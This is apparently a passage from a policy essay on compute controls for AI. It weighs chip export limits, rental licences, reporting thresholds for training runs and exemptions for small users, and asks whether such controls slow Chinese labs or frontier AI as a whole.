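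US rules already contain a few caps. The provision that stopped H20 sales in 2025 depends on the size of the finished supercomputer, and exporters may send China at most half as many H200s as they ship to American customers. But per-chip limits are much easier to enforce, because an exporter can read a chip's performance off its data sheet. To enforce a cap, someone has to know how many chips each buyer already has and whether two buyers are actually the same organization.

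Counters built into the chips could help. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they would not resist tampering well. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Belfield mentions that severe limits on the links between chips could also stop buyers from combining many of them into one large cluster. The United States tried a mild version in 2022. DeepSeek then trained V3 on H800s, which complied with that limit, so an effective limit would have to be much tighter.

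### What each instrument costs ordinary firms

| Instrument | Whom it restricts | Common way round it | Cost to ordinary firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-chip performance limit | Buyers who want the best chips | More of a weaker chip | Low, unless their cloud supplier runs short |
| Cap on total quantity | Owners of large clusters | Dividing chips among several owners | Low for firms well below the cap |
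| Licence for cloud rental | Firms that rent on a large scale | Shell companies and many small contracts | Identity checks and dearer rentals |
| Limits on memory and chipmaking tools | Everyone who uses the target country's own chips | Stockpiles and smuggling | High, because weaker chips become scarce too |
| Reporting rule for large training runs | Nobody directly | False reports or smaller runs | Almost none |

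Limits on memory and chipmaking tools are the least targeted of these controls. They raise the price of Huawei's Ascend chips even for a factory that needs nothing better, although a worldwide memory shortage accounts for part of the increase. But without these limits, the leading labs could make up for much of the Ascend's weakness by using more chips. Lifting the limits to spare ordinary firms the higher prices would therefore undo a good part of the restriction on the leading labs.

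Requiring rental licences only above a threshold lowers the cost to ordinary firms. American auditors had found the Bureau of Industry and Security already overstretched by controls on hardware, so Tan expected cloud companies to do most of the customer checks, which would raise their costs. Tan suggested strict checks only for blacklisted organisations and their affiliates, with audits for renters above a certain amount of compute. The November 2026 rule also has a threshold, and a firm that rents a dozen GPUs is far below it.

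Export controls can also harm firms that have nothing to do with AI. When the United States extended its controls in 2025 to companies owned by blacklisted Chinese firms, China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets. Tan notes that American tariffs were also part of the reason, and that both governments later suspended these measures for a year.

A reporting rule does not stop anyone from training a model, so its value depends on what a government does with the reports. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued for such rules on the grounds that larger training runs were producing more capable models, which could do more harm. The European Union imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The American threshold was 10²⁶ until President Trump revoked the order that set it in January 2025.

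DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which put it below both the European and American thresholds even though it came within months of the American frontier. Kimi K3 probably exceeded the European threshold but not the American one. Thresholds can miss capable models partly because some computation improves a model far more than the same amount used elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of hard science questions and o1 scored 77%, though the additional training probably took less than a tenth of the original compute. Some of the gain came from o1 doing more reasoning before it answered.

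Epoch AI still considers thresholds useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, since a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts. The compute figures would be more useful if someone could check them, but Ansari found that neither the European nor the American rule came with an independent technical way to do so.

### Whether rules should leave small users alone

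Belfield thinks limits on compute should cover only the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and should mostly exclude small-scale computing. Belfield and co-authors estimated that such chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and less than one in 400,000 of all chips, and called the result "a high fence but a very small yard". They make up a larger share of the chips AI companies use, because the totals include chips for phones and other everyday devices.

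The proposal is practical because only a few companies carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year by Belfield's count, so a regulator could examine each one. Those companies can also handle the paperwork. On this view, chip controls are well aimed even if most Chinese AI firms never notice them.

The main objection is that a dangerous use may need very little compute. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. At ChinaTalk's average rate for inference, that many tokens would take about 38 hours on one H100 and cost about $75 at $2 an hour. A frontier model may cost several times as much to run, but a criminal group could still easily afford it. Running 100,000 such attacks in a month, however,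 would take about 5,200 H100s. A limit on compute can therefore restrict large-scale misuse even when it cannot prevent an individual attack.

The compute required for a given capability also falls every year. In an older projection, CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that better algorithms and cheaper hardware would together cut training costs about 1,000-fold over five years. If algorithms alone become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. The 760 H100s that a Chinese company may rent at one site without a licence could perform that many operations in about four months. This somewhat overstates what the smaller run could achieve, because some of the algorithmic improvements work best in very large runs.

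Much of the research behind this progress uses too little compute for a limit to constrain it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates the compute used to develop methods found in leading open models. FlashAttention, a widely used method that reduces slow reads and writes to a chip's memory, took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations to develop. A single H800 could do that in 22 days at the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3. Other methods take far more, and a lab also has to test which ones still work in a large model.

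Belfield would raise the threshold over time so that it continued to cover only a few frontier systems. This would keep the burden small, but a capability serious enough for review one year would escape review a few years later, despite being just as dangerous. A fixed threshold avoids that problem but covers a growing number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators would have to either handle a large number of models or keep raising the limit.

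The remaining argument for restricting compute is that it gives others time to prepare. That argument depends on whom the restriction delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) shows that withholding a powerful model delays only those who have no other way to get something similar. In the paper's illustrative case, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and defenders such as small software teams after 1.43 years, so withholding the model would delay the defenders longer.

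Commey assumed these rates, so they are not evidence that attackers are faster, but the reasoning also applies to chips. A state agency may be able to smuggle chips or rent them through a front company, which a small security firm is unlikely to try. Exempting small users, as Belfield proposes, reduces this problem because the rule then doesn't cover most small defenders.

### Slowing China or slowing frontier AI

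Export controls restrict compute by nationality, so they can slow Chinese labs without limiting American ones. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a strategy. The other half uses industrial policy and partnerships to widen the American lead and speed the country towards artificial general intelligence. People who worry about China getting ahead will welcome both halves, but it is much less obvious that the controls help if the concern is that everyone is moving too fast.

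Anthropic's chief executive thinks advanced-chip controls do constrain Chinese AI firms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that companies must slow down to make their models safe. Companies in democracies would agree on limits first, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with China. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei also asks Washington in the essay not to sell China powerful chips and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. The slowdown and the chip controls fit together because a leader can slow down without being overtaken only while its lead lasts.

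Amodei writes that an extra year or two of work on safety could greatly reduce the risk. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, and the controls account for perhaps three to five of those months even if they halved Chinese labs' compute. American labs could use the whole lead for safety work and still get less than a year, which is presumably one reason Amodei also wants an agreement with China.

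Critics of this approach say competition with China makes American labs and politicians less willing to slow down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how companies and governments have used the rivalry to argue against safety rules. In 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation after supporters warned that America could otherwise lose the race, though the ban did not become law. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes the same argument in response to Amodei's proposal to slow down.

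This is good evidence that people cite the race to argue against regulation, but not that export controls cause them to. American politicians would probably worry about China even without the controls, and might worry more if Chinese labs could buy any chip they wanted. Abiri also argues that leads don't last, citing a fall in the performance gap from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. If so, it makes little sense to give up safety rules to gain a lead, or to count on a lead to provide time for safety work.

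The controls have not stopped frontier AI from speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, a year and a half after the first controls. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

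Other causes explain this acceleration better than the controls do. Epoch AI links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The controls may still have helped American labs a little by leaving them more chips. If Chinese firms would otherwise have bought a tenth of Nvidia's output, the controls left everyone else with about 11% more. That much extra compute is worth about three weeks of progress under the formula that relates compute to lag.

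The controls may do more harm by making an agreement with China harder to reach. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry attacked Amodei's essay, and Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Some cooperation remains possible despite this hostility. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, praises the White House for taking steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

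Limiting everyone's compute would be a more direct way to slow the frontier. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the length of the tasks that AI can complete. They conclude that its growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grew half as fast, task length would take twice as long to double. Their model assumes that AI cannot keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone. If that assumption is wrong, limiting compute would slow progress less than they expect.

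Belfield's proposal would apply such limits to the United States as well. Countries would receive advanced chips only if they followed common safety rules for frontier training and accepted monitoring. China could then regain access by complying, which the current controls do not allow. Belfield acknowledged that the scheme would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and methods that need less compute, but wrote in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small and that self-sufficient chip production was years if not decades away. Epoch AI's median estimate is now that smuggled chips provide about a third of the compute inside China.

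Labs could also agree to limit something other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but objects that this one ignores reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress.

Monitoring becomes harder as frontier models need less compute. In a forum post, backslashN warns that clusters too small to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models, if they cannot already. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take 39,000 H800s, which would be hard to hide. A run of 10²⁵ operations in the same time would take about 3,900, and inspectors would have to find every building that could hold that many.
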